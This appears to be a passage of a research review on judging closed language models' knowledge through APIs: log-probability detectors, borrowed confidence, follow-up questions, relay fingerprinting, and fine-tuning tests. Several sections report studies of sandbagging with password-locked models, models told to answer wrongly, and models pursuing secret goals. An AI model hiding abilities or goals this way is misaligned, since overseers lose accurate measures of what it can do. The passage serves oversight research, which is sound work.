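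A detector that receives the tokens could also improve its score by recognizing the wording of refusals. A response counted as right if it contained the reference answer anywhere, so a refusal normally counted as a hallucination. The open-weight models also kept writing after finishing their answers, and both the labels and the detectors used the extra text. Goldshtein and colleagues compare GURI only with detectors based on probabilities. Comparing it with a classifier that reads only the text of the answers would show how much of the improvement depends on gray-box access.

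### Moving a detector to another model

Collecting thousands of labeled answers for every new model takes a lot of work, so both groups tested whether a detector trained on one model works on another. Without further training, LOS-Net did better than chance but no better than simple probability scores. After less than a minute of training on the new model's answers, it beat the best simple score in 15 of 18 cases. Bar-Shalom and colleagues had more success detecting whether a book was in a model's training data, a task on which LOS-Net worked for most new models without any adjustment.

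When transferred to another model without further training, GURI beat a transferred LOS-Net in 17 of 18 cases, by 0.11 to 0.14 on average, depending on the dataset. It also beat simple confidence scores in 17 cases, which LOS-Net did in only 7. All 18 transfers were between open-weight models, so it is a guess that a researcher could train GURI on an open-weight model's answers to a set of exam questions and apply it to a closed model's answers to similar questions.

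Changing the dataset reduces detection performance more than changing the model. GURI still slightly outperformed LOS-Net when transferred between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, but both detectors performed close to chance when transferred to or from Natural Questions. This may be because only Natural Questions came with source texts. When both the model and the dataset changed, GURI no longer beat simple confidence scores on average.

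### Asking for confidence, or borrowing it

When an API returns no log-probabilities, the simplest substitute is to ask the model how confident it is. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, tried this when neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude-v1.3 exposed probabilities. They used twelve sets of multiple-choice questions, eight of them from MMLU, and asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 in the same reply. GPT-4's stated confidence had an AUROC of only about 0.65, and GPT-3.5's was close to chance. Trying 24 versions of the prompt made little difference.

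One problem was that the models used so few values. GPT-4 gave only eight different numbers across all the questions and gave 0.9 half the time, so those answers can't be ranked against each other. Llama 2, an open-weight model, produced 1,456 different probabilities on the same questions.

Shrivastava and colleagues then borrowed the missing probabilities. They kept the closed model's answer but used Llama 2's probability for its own answer to the same question as the confidence score, even if Llama 2 had chosen a different option. They also tried a weighted average of this score and the closed model's stated confidence. The AUROCs were:

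| Closed model | Stated confidence | Llama 2's probability | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

For GPT-4, the probabilities borrowed from Llama 2 were hardly better than GPT-4's own stated confidence, but combining the two was better than using either alone. Most of that improvement came from breaking ties between answers with the same stated confidence, since giving Llama 2's probability a weight of 0.1% achieved 87% of the gain. The method requires one request to the closed model and one run of the open-weight model. Replacing the single stated confidence with a score based on five samples from GPT-4 raised the combination's AUROC to 0.741.

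Shrivastava and colleagues emphasize higher figures, such as 84.6% for their best method on GPT-4. These figures use a different measure, also called AUC, which averages a model's accuracy as it answers more and more of the questions, starting with those it is most confident about. Random confidence scores would give GPT-4 73.5% on this measure because it answers 73.5% of the questions correctly.

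Llama 2's probability can substitute for GPT-4's confidence because the two models find many of the same questions hard, even though Llama 2 has no access to what GPT-4 knows. Ashuach and colleagues' probes worked across models for the same reason. Shrivastava and colleagues support this explanation by comparing two sizes of Llama 2. The correlation between which questions GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered correctly was 0.39 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter version, and the larger version was the better substitute. In a sandwiching experiment, confidence borrowed from another model could help a non-expert decide which answers to distrust.

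### Fifty follow-up questions

Asking a model many questions after it answers may reveal more than asking only how confident it is. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) ask a model roughly 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer. Some are relevant, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" Others, mostly written by GPT-4, have little to do with the answer. A linear classifier learns from graded answers how to weight the model's probabilities of "yes". Cooney and colleagues' 50-question lie detector works in much the same way, though its questions are unrelated to the conversation.

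The table shows how well this method predicted correct answers on GSM8K's school math problems and on programming problems. The one-question column gives the results when the model was asked only about its confidence, after it had answered.

| Task and model | Semantic entropy | One question | About 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, GPT-3.5 | 0.750 | 0.453 | 0.775 |
| Math, GPT-4o-mini | 0.555 | 0.547 | 0.732 |
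| Programming, GPT-3.5 | 0.535 | 0.424 | 0.680 |
| Programming, GPT-4o-mini | 0.560 | 0.522 | 0.792 |

The single question was nearly useless, and GPT-3.5 was more likely to express confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The full set of questions was clearly informative. The comparison isn't quite fair to semantic entropy, which uses no labels. The grading is also imperfect, because it was done by GPT-4o, which may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-4o-mini.

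With log-probabilities, the method needs about 50 short requests per answer, which can run in parallel. Without them, a researcher can ask each question several times and count how often the model says yes. In a test with GPT-3.5, Sam and colleagues simulated this by drawing samples from the API's probabilities, and the AUROC fell by less than 0.02. However, taking ten samples for each of 50 questions would require 500 requests per answer.

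Sam and colleagues also ran the method on Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, where they could compare it with methods that use internal access. On questions with free-form answers, the follow-ups predicted correctness better than a linear classifier trained on the model's hidden state. The hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a classifier trained on it can easily pick up patterns that hold only in its training data. When the researchers trained both classifiers on one set of questions and tested them on another, the hidden-state classifier fell to chance, about 0.49, while the follow-up classifier reached 0.90 in one direction and 0.79 in the other. These results don't mean that the answers to 50 follow-up questions contain more information than the activations from which the model computes them.

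One of their experiments comes closer to testing for latent knowledge. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini hidden instructions to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly, so the models presumably still had many of the right answers available. A classifier trained on the follow-ups distinguished these models from helpful ones with 87% and 93% accuracy, respectively. The probabilities of the possible answers alone gave 85% and 90%, so the extra questions added little on this task. The classifier also identified only which instruction the model had received, not the answer it was withholding.

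None of the closed models in these log-probability experiments writes a hidden chain of reasoning before it answers. LOS-Net and GURI might do much worse on a reasoning model, because the log-probabilities of its final answer depend heavily on the chain. Follow-up questions might be less affected, because each one makes the model process the finished answer again. But a reasoning model may write a new chain before it says yes or no, and the probability of "yes" would then depend heavily on that chain. The results for stated confidence are from 2023 and are weak evidence of how well a reasoning model can judge its own answers.

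### Repeated samples and text embeddings

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) made repeated sampling a standard way to check closed models for unsupported statements. Later researchers have tried to avoid the cost of the additional samples. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) uses a single response and the embeddings of its tokens.

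Wilson and Akrout compute these embeddings by running open-weight models on their own computer, rather than using a provider's embedding service, and record a vector for every token in the response. They fit one matrix to truthful responses and another to hallucinated ones, so that each matrix predicts a token's vector from the previous token's. They classify a new response as a hallucination if the matrix fitted to hallucinations predicts its vectors better. The method requires labeled responses but no extra requests to the closed model.

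The results vary widely between datasets. With vectors from Llama 3, the method identified false summaries in HaluEval with a balanced accuracy of 99.3%. On FELM, where people labeled individual statements in chatbot answers, it reached 68.4%, about the same as the 67.1% from asking GPT-4 to judge the statements. HaluEval pairs reference summaries with false ones that a chatbot wrote for the benchmark, so a classifier may succeed there by distinguishing two writing styles. The FELM result is also slightly inflated because the researchers report each accuracy at the cutoff that maximizes it.

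Wilson and Akrout compared their method with SelfCheckGPT on a set of 238 generated biographies. They measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are really false, averaged over different cutoffs. Flagging sentences at random would score 73.0%, since most are false. SelfCheckGPT scored 82.0%, and the new method averaged 83.4% across five embedding models. SelfCheckGPT was better at picking out the true sentences. The test used only 32 of the biographies, so the two methods may be equally good.

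A separate model computes the vectors from the finished text, although Wilson and Akrout describe them as observations of the closed model's internal state. Like the output of an embedding service, the vectors can help identify text that resembles known errors, but they provide no information about the model that wrote the text beyond what the text contains.

### Wrong answers that a model repeats

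Repeated sampling misses errors that a model makes every time. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, found enough of these errors in commercial models to build a fingerprinting tool on them. They ask a model for lists of obscure numerical facts, then ask about each fact again with different prompts or settings. They keep the questions that the model always answers the same way, right or wrong, and record those answers as the model's fingerprint.

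In tests on four models, each model repeated its recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time in new conversations, while other models gave the same answers only 44% to 79% of the time. With even more obscure questions, the models repeated their own earlier answers only 39% to 45% of the time. Models therefore give stable and often distinctive answers to questions that are not well known but not so obscure that the model is purely guessing.

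These rates combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show how common repeated errors are, but they do show that agreement between samples is poor evidence of correctness near the limits of a model's knowledge. Rewording the question won't always help either, since Fang and colleagues kept questions partly because the answers stayed the same when the prompt changed. A stable error also doesn't show whether the model ever learned the true value.

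### Which model is answering

Fang and colleagues built the fingerprints to check whether an API serves the advertised model. Many customers reach closed models through relays, companies that resell access and forward requests to a provider. A relay can save money by sending some or all requests to a cheaper model, and the customer sees only the returned text.

Their test allows for a model sometimes giving different answers to the same question. The fingerprint of Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 224 questions, and the official version changed its answer to about three of them (1.3%) on a repeat run. Because the true rate could be higher than this small count suggests, the test uses the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, about 4.4%. An honest relay should therefore differ on no more than about ten questions, apart from chance variation. The test flagged one relay that differed on about 30 questions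 (13.4%). Another differed on about 12 (5.4%), which is well within the range of chance.

In controlled tests with 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement model was in the same price tier or a cheaper one, and it raised no false alarms. Fang and colleagues then tested 28 endpoints on six relay platforms and flagged seven, six of which were labeled as Claude models. On platforms that offered the same Claude models at two price levels, the cheaper level was flagged more often. A flag shows that the answers differ from the official model's by more than chance, but it doesn't prove deliberate substitution.

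If a relay substitutes a different model in an oversight study, a detector trained on one model's log-probabilities would be scoring another's. If the relay does this for only some requests, twenty samples may disagree because two models wrote them, and the researcher would mistake this for uncertainty. In simulations, a version of the test that asks every question twice detected such mixing 95% of the time once the substitute's share of requests reached a threshold of between 15% and 55%, depending on the models.

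With an existing fingerprint, one audit cost only $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Customers can avoid the relay by buying access directly from the provider, but the test uses the official endpoint as its standard, so it can't verify that the provider itself serves the model it advertises.

### Text-only queries about training data

If a model's training data included accounts of Lewin's experiment, ignorance becomes a less likely explanation for "democratic". Most methods for detecting training data use log-probabilities, but *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that needs only text.

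One test for memorization checks whether a model, given the beginning of a document, writes the real next token. It then repeats the check with excerpts from three similar documents placed in front. The excerpts often help the model predict the next token if the document is new to it, but if the model has memorized the document, they more often make a correct prediction wrong. For one patent text from the training data of a small open-weight model, the excerpts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11. For a patent text from 2025, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1. The score is the share of these changes that were for the worse, which is 0.85 for the memorized text and 0.09 for the new one.

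The excerpts change the prediction at only about 10% of positions, so testing every position wastes most of the requests. Lau and colleagues instead test 16 positions per document, chosen from wording the document shares with the excerpts. Choosing positions at random takes about three times as many requests to work as well.

On eleven open-weight models with known training data, the text-only method separated datasets the models had seen from those they hadn't with an AUROC of 0.952. The best method using log-probabilities reached 0.961, and three others scored between 0.585 and 0.759. The text-only method achieved 98% of the best log-probability method's gain over chance. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the unseen datasets, it detected 89% of the seen ones, compared with 70% for the best log-probability method. Every unseen dataset dates from after the models' training, so both methods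 may have benefited from differences in subject or style. The comparison also doesn't measure the value of internal access, and it concerns whole datasets, so it couldn't show whether a model had read one particular account of Lewin's experiment.

The method then failed on commercial APIs, for which Lau and colleagues had designed it. They audited five models with up to 3,200 requests per dataset (two requests at each of 16 positions in 100 documents). The method requires the model to continue a partly written reply, which some providers no longer allow for their newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted such requests, but without preceding excerpts, 93% of their replies were in the voice of a chat assistant instead of continuing the document. The correct token appeared at only about 1% of positions. For two DeepSeek models and Kimi-k2.6, the method did not clearly distinguish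 datasets the models had probably seen from datasets published in 2026.

MMLU scored no higher than the recent datasets on any of the five models, but this is not good evidence that the models never trained on it. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict such familiar text so well that the excerpts can change few of their predictions.

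## Fine-tuning through an API as a test of what a model knows

When log-probabilities and samples don't show why a closed model answered "democratic", a researcher can have the provider fine-tune the model and then ask again. The test has four steps:

1. Put a large set of exam questions to the model and grade its answers.
2. Fine-tune the model on other questions with truthful answers, or with the best answers available.
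3. Put the first set of questions to the tuned model.
4. If the score has jumped, infer that the model already held many of the answers and that the training only made it give them.

If a model appears to know something after fine-tuning, it may have known it already, or the training may have taught it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls the first possibility elicitation and the second creation. It warns against assuming that training on example answers only elicits, because good enough examples can teach a model behavior it would never have produced by itself.

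Bowman and colleagues call a model capable if fine-tuning gets it to perform well, so by their definition a jump in performance after fine-tuning is enough to show capability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, use a stricter definition, under which a model has a capability only if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the capability, such as one that includes a dictionary for a translation task, doesn't count. A sandwiching study needs the stricter definition if it is meant to test whether better questions would have worked.

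### Ruling out that the training taught the answer

The basic control is to test the model on facts that the training questions don't cover. Learning the capital of Peru doesn't help a model recall Lewin's experiment, so a large gain on unrelated facts is unlikely to come from teaching. This control is weaker for skills, because a few hundred worked algebra problems may teach a method that also solves the test problems.

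Commercial services also seem to be poor at teaching facts. *FineTuneBench* (2024) tested five models that customers could fine-tune through an API, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the training data updated something the models already knew, such as a medical guideline, average accuracy on new questions about the update was 19%. The two Gemini models learned nothing new. Fine-tuning that barely teaches the facts in its training data is unlikely to have taught facts that were missing from it. But training this weak could also fail to bring out knowledge the model has, so a lack of improvement is poor evidence that the model doesn't have it.

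A second control is to use very few examples, which leaves less room for teaching. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give a way to measure how much usable information a model takes from its training data. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Let L be the final model's average loss on new questions. For n examples, the excess description length is

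EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L

Suppose a model starts by giving each of four options a probability of 25%, for a loss of 2 bits per question. If one example is enough to make it answer everything correctly, the EDL is 2 bits. If its loss instead falls steadily from 2 bits to 0 over 1,000 examples, the EDL is about 1,000 bits. The scores before and after training are the same in both cases, but the model took in far more information in the second.

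A single example can have a large effect by showing the model which of its existing abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example shows it which kind of answer to give. Their cases are simplified models of learning, and they leave the experimental test to a companion paper.

They also warn that models learn the format of an answer quickly, which can look like a gain in ability. To help separate the two, the researcher trains another copy of the model on the same questions with the answers shuffled. These data still teach the model to reply with a single letter, for example, but not which letter is right. If the score rises as much as it did with correct labels, the original model may have been answering in a form that the grader rejected. The comparison is only approximate, since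 long training on wrong answers can also teach a model to give them.

Another control is to fine-tune a weaker model that probably lacks the knowledge on the same data. If the weaker model gains as much, the training itself probably caused the improvement. A smaller gain is harder to interpret, because a weaker model may also learn less from the same examples.

Researchers should also fix the amount of training in advance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that there will always be some way to improve a model's score on a task, so it is unclear when to stop trying.

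Even with all these controls, a changed answer to one question proves little. If a model got 200 four-option questions wrong and the tuned model picked at random among the other three options for each, it would get about 67 right. Such random changes would show in the overall score because they would also make some correct answers wrong. For the Lewin question alone, a researcher could repeat the training with different examples and check whether the tuned model chooses "authoritarian" each time.

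### Models that hide an ability

Greenblatt and colleagues tested the inference on open-weight models whose abilities they had hidden themselves. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the model without the password and compared its resulting score with the score it got when given the password.

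For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, training repeatedly on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Doing the same on MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because multiple-choice answers are less informative and easier to memorize. A sandwiching study on MMLU therefore can't rule out teaching by using only a handful of examples, and has to depend more on the other controls.

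Training on 512 examples from one group of subjects also usually unlocked performance on the others about as well as training on a mixture did, although the results on MMLU varied by subject. This held even when each group had its own password. A model can't learn history from biology answers, so this is good evidence that the training released knowledge already present in the model.

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model. The locked models then outperformed Llama 7B, so they can't have copied all of their performance from it, but they still did worse than they had with the password. This is encouraging for oversight researchers who only have demonstrations from non-experts, though such a test would underestimate what the model can do.

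As a control, the researchers trained the locked models on answers from the weak model those models had been imitating. Scores should have stayed the same, but they rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The increase was small compared with the effect of good demonstrations, and was largest with four times as much training. Some of the gain in any such test may therefore come from training disturbing the model, regardless of what the examples contain.

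Casademunt and colleagues found a similar result in censored Qwen3 models. Training the models on examples of honesty, such as an assistant admitting that its previous answer was dishonest, led them to state many of the censored facts. Training on Alpaca, a control dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, also produced high honesty scores. The researchers suggest that standard chat data may make models more honest. The examples of honesty may therefore not be why the models stated the facts.

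*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) shows how easily testers can draw the wrong conclusion when they don't know the right answer in advance. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities behind a password, and a second team had to find those two. The second team classified one of the five models correctly without training them, and two after fine-tuning them on single demonstrations written by a stronger model.

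The training did recover the hidden abilities. It raised the scores of Cedar, a model that underperformed on many tasks, above the level that the password unlocked. But it also raised the scores of honest models:

| Model | Task | Gap hidden by the password | Gain from one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak (sandbagging) | hacking exercises | 13 points | 35–36 points |
| Baobab (honest) | graduate-level science questions | none | 10 points |
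| Llama-3.1-8B (honest, weaker) | reasoning tasks | none | 10 points |

Oak gained almost three times as much as it had been hiding, so most of its gain was probably ordinary improvement. Treating the whole gain as concealed ability would have badly overestimated how much ability was concealed. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest increase on the test itself, which biases every gain upward. Choosing the stage using a separate set of questions would avoid this bias.

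In tic-tac-toe, fine-tuning clearly taught the models how to win. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in its one demonstration. Most of the models scored near 100%, whether or not they had been hiding any ability.

Training on one task and testing on another did not solve the problem. Training Cedar on a single science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, which fits a model underperforming across tasks. But training the honest Llama model on a coding example raised its reasoning score by 10 points, as much as training on the reasoning tasks did. Oak, which hid only its hacking ability, showed almost no transfer from other tasks.

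Taylor and colleagues also tried an internal method, using probes trained to detect deception. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tasks but missed Oak, whose hidden ability fine-tuning recovered. However, the team ran out of time to try fine-tuning on Oak's hacking task during the game and did so only afterwards. A probe can also score a single reply, whereas fine-tuning shows what a model can do on a whole task.

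All these hidden abilities may be unusually easy to recover because the locked models had recently practiced giving the right answers. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a tiny model from the start of its training, unlocking it took two to four times as much data. They expect training to be much less efficient when a model produces good answers less readily, and they consider their results less informative about ordinary failures, such as the one in the Lewin example, than about deliberate sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still uses password-locked models, but adds a version whose activations also change when the password is missing, on the assumption that this makes the ability harder to recover.

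### Tests on closed models

*Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), provides the best example of a comparison between two models trained on the same data. They fine-tuned models to predict their own behavior, using OpenAI's API for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the hosting company Fireworks's API for the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. For example, a model might have to predict the second character of its reply to a certain prompt without writing the reply.

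Before training, GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as someone who always guessed the most common answer. After about 30,000 examples, it was right 49.4% of the time on kinds of prompts it had not trained on. To find out whether the examples alone could explain this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behavior:

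| Model whose behavior is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model could, so the difference can't be due to one of them being a better learner. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. The training may well have taught each model a new skill, but that skill seems to draw on information that only the model itself has. This is enough for a test of latent knowledge, because the purpose is to find out where the information came from.

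However, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5, and the models could not predict features of long replies, such as the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer. Llama predicted changes in its own answers with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted changes in Llama's answers with 76.5% accuracy. The lack of advantage here matters for sandwiching, where the user's questions may have led the model to the wrong answer.

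In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes. They wrote 385 high-school questions and used each in two examples, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. In each example, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant replied honestly. None of the 770 examples mentioned hidden goals.

The researchers then gave the model long tasks with instructions to pursue a secret goal, such as booking only expensive American Airlines flights, and not to reveal it. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had a hidden goal. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden goals detected with the share of admissions that were true, and has a maximum of 1. The score rose from 0 before training to 0.98 afterwards. When there was no secret goal, the tuned model claimed to have one at most 1%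 of the time, so it had not learned to confess to everything. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

The training can't have taught the model these goals, because they appeared only in the later instructions. The experiment shows that a small set of unrelated examples can make a closed model disclose information it has. But this information was in the model's context, and reporting it is probably much easier than reporting a fact the model learned in training and fails to recall. The tuned model also reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded.

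### Training a model to judge its own answers

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's estimate of whether an answer is right. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) tried this on open-weight Llama 2 and Mistral models. They trained a model to predict whether its own answers had been graded right or wrong. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat simpler methods, including asking the untrained model and comparing ten samples.

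On MMLU questions without answer options, fine-tuning worked better than a small classifier trained on the unchanged model's final-layer activations. It also transferred better from multiple-choice questions to open ones. A researcher can therefore learn more by fine-tuning a model than by probing it unchanged.

Kapoor and colleagues then tested what the models had learned. In one control, they kept the right-or-wrong marks but replaced the model's answers with incorrect ones, so the training could only teach which kinds of questions the model tends to miss. This version did about as well as the classifier on activations but clearly worse than normal fine-tuning. Recognizing difficult questions therefore explains much, but not all, of the performance.

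Another test counts against the idea that the models were drawing on knowledge of themselves. Mistral 7B learned to predict Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did. Classifiers trained on OpenAI's text embeddings also matched the one trained on activations. A researcher who fine-tunes a closed model to rate its own answers may get useful confidence scores, but can't treat them as evidence of latent knowledge without training a second model on the same data. Binder and colleagues describe earlier results on this question by Kadavath and colleagues as mixed but generally positive.

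*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) trains models to say "I don't know" when they lack an answer. It first samples several answers to each training question to estimate how well the model knows the fact, then adjusts the strength of the training to match. According to the paper, this is because a mismatch between what a model knows and what it is fine-tuned to say often leads to false answers. The same precaution would make sense in a test of latent knowledge, since training a model on answers it doesn't know may teach it to guess.

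### What the service hides

Most of these controls can run through an API, because they only require different training files. But the customer can't see what the provider does with those files. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), users of its fine-tuning service received a copy of the model after each pass through the data, saw its loss and accuracy on a validation set, and could adjust some training settings. Other settings and training methods were available only to customers who worked directly with OpenAI's staff. The company has been winding down the service since May 2026.

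Binder and colleagues note that OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes its models, which makes it hard to know how far a few examples have changed a model, since the effect depends on which weights the training can alter and by how much. A customer who can only supply examples and choose a few settings also can't add the penalty that Kapoor and colleagues used to keep their models from departing too far from their original predictions. Without that penalty, AUROC fell only from 0.716 to 0.702, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 10.8% to 29.9%.

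The service also withholds gradients, the numbers that determine how each example changes the weights. With them, a researcher could estimate which examples pushed the model toward "authoritarian" and whether any of them plausibly taught it the answer. Estimating the EDL, Donoway and colleagues' measure, requires less information. A researcher could do it if the service reported the loss at each step of the first pass through the data and the loss on new questions afterwards. The reported loss would have to cover only the answers, or it would also reflect what the model learned about format.

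Providers may also screen training data, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. If a filter removed examples from one training file but not from another, a comparison between correct and shuffled labels would no longer be fair. Files full of deliberately wrong answers might be especially likely to trigger such a filter.

The customer also cannot confirm that the tuned model started from the one the public uses. A company's chat product may run a newer version, or add its own instructions and filters. Researchers doing a sandwiching study could reduce this problem by running their conversations on the exact version that the provider offers for fine-tuning. The result would then apply to that version, whatever the chat product uses.

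Fine-tuning an open-weight model on a hosting company's servers avoids many of these difficulties. Binder and colleagues could report that Fireworks used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Some hosts may also return log-probabilities or let customers download the tuned weights. Even if they don't, a researcher can download the original model, repeat the training elsewhere and inspect the activations at each stage. If a probe ranked "authoritarian" above "democratic" before the training, and the tuned model then gave that answer, this would be much stronger evidence of prior knowledge than a higher score alone. However, the evidence would be about Llama, and a closed model may have learned different facts.

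## What providers offer, restrict and have withdrawn

A researcher's access to a signal depends on the provider, the model and the date. OpenAI, for example, restricted log-probabilities on its reasoning models well before it began winding down fine-tuning. The table shows which signals were available from six providers in November 2026, unless an entry gives another date. A question mark means that the provider's current policy is unconfirmed.

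| Provider | Log-probabilities | Scoring of supplied text | Temperature control | Embeddings | Fine-tuning | Visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and some reasoning models with reasoning off; up to 20 alternatives per token in a user's test | No, output tokens only | 0 to 2, but not while a model reasons | Separate models (August 2026) | Active existing customers only, until January 6, 2027 | No |
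| Anthropic | None on Claude-v1.3 (2023) | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Google | Refused on Gemini 2.0 Flash (undated user reports) | ? | ? | ? | Two Gemini models (2024) | ? |
| xAI | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| DeepSeek | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Mistral | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The evidence on Anthropic and Google is thin and partly old. The Anthropic entry comes from Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments, and the evidence on Google consists of two complaints on its developer forum. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Podivin requested log-probabilities through an endpoint that accepts requests in OpenAI's format and got an error. A reply confirmed that the endpoint did not yet support them. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, the original poster tried Google's own software library and learned that the model did not support them either. Both examples use Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they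 don't show what Google's newer models return.

The limits of the DeepSeek and Mistral APIs matter less when a researcher can instead use one of the companies' open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Mistral-7B.

### How OpenAI restricted log-probabilities

The first signal withdrawn was the log-probability of text that the customer supplies. OpenAI's original completions endpoint could return a prompt with a log-probability for each token. A researcher could send the question about the Volvo B58 bus with "Volvo Buses" as the answer and see how likely the model was to write it. OpenAI now labels that endpoint "legacy", and its documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists the endpoint as unsupported for that model. The newer chat endpoint returns log-probabilities only for output tokens, according to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*.

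Researchers might get around this with a chat endpoint setting that lets customers add up to 100 to a token's logit, which is usually enough to force the model to write that token. A researcher could try to make the model write "Volvo Buses" one token at a time and read the log-probability at each step. But a user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that OpenAI masks the values of tokens sampled from below the top 20. If so, the method would fail for the unlikely answers that matter most.

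The same user dates the next restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and says no reasoning model had returned log-probabilities since. The restriction at first affected only a separate line of models, but it reached the main line with GPT-5. The developer who started the thread had used log-probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as a measure of confidence, and had to stop after switching to GPT-5 mini. According to the reply, even the GPT-5 version that answered without reasoning did not return log-probabilities.

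OpenAI partly restored access to log-probabilities in later models. Its reasoning models have a reasoning effort setting, and on some of them the lowest value, "none", turns off the hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept requests for log-probabilities only at "none", and the same limit applies to temperature and top_p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens. Requests that include any of the three at another effort level return an error, as they do at every level on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. "None" was the default on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so developers could get log-probabilities from both without changing the setting. OpenAI changed the default to "medium" with GPT-5.5, released on April 24, 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

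### Faults that users found

Log probabilities did not always work where they were officially supported. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, several users tested them with reasoning off. One user got up to five alternatives per token from GPT-5.1. On GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, requests for one alternative succeeded, but requests for two or more caused a server error. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request still failed on GPT-5.4 mini.

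A list of one is enough for some purposes. If a model answers "True" with a probability of 0.9, "False" can have at most 0.1, so P(True) is still usable. With four lettered options, a list of one gives the probability of the chosen letter but not of the runner-up, so in the Lewin example the researcher would learn how confident the model was in "democratic" but not in "authoritarian".

Another fault arises with OpenAI's structured outputs, which force a reply into a fixed format and so are a natural way to make a model return one label. The user who started *GPT-5.1/5.2* found that GPT-5.1 returned nine log-probabilities for a free-form reply and none for a structured one. GPT-5.2 also returned an empty list with structured outputs, while GPT-4.1 handled the same combination correctly. Asking for a single letter in the prompt avoids the problem, but the model occasionally replies in the wrong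 form.

A third complaint is about sampling. A user in the first of these threads says that GPT-5 models used to reject any top_p value except 0.98, and suspects that newer ones may accept other values but ignore them. A top_p of 0.98 would exclude the least likely tokens, which together have at most 2% of the probability. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure, but the possibility of such a cutoff is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from an answer's absence from a closed model's samples.

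### The GPT-6 models

GPT-6 made access depend even more on the choice of model. OpenAI released seven general-purpose models in this family between September and November 2026:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Can reasoning be switched off? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | No | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | Yes | Implied, with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Yes | Implied, with reasoning off |
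| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | No | No, by implication |
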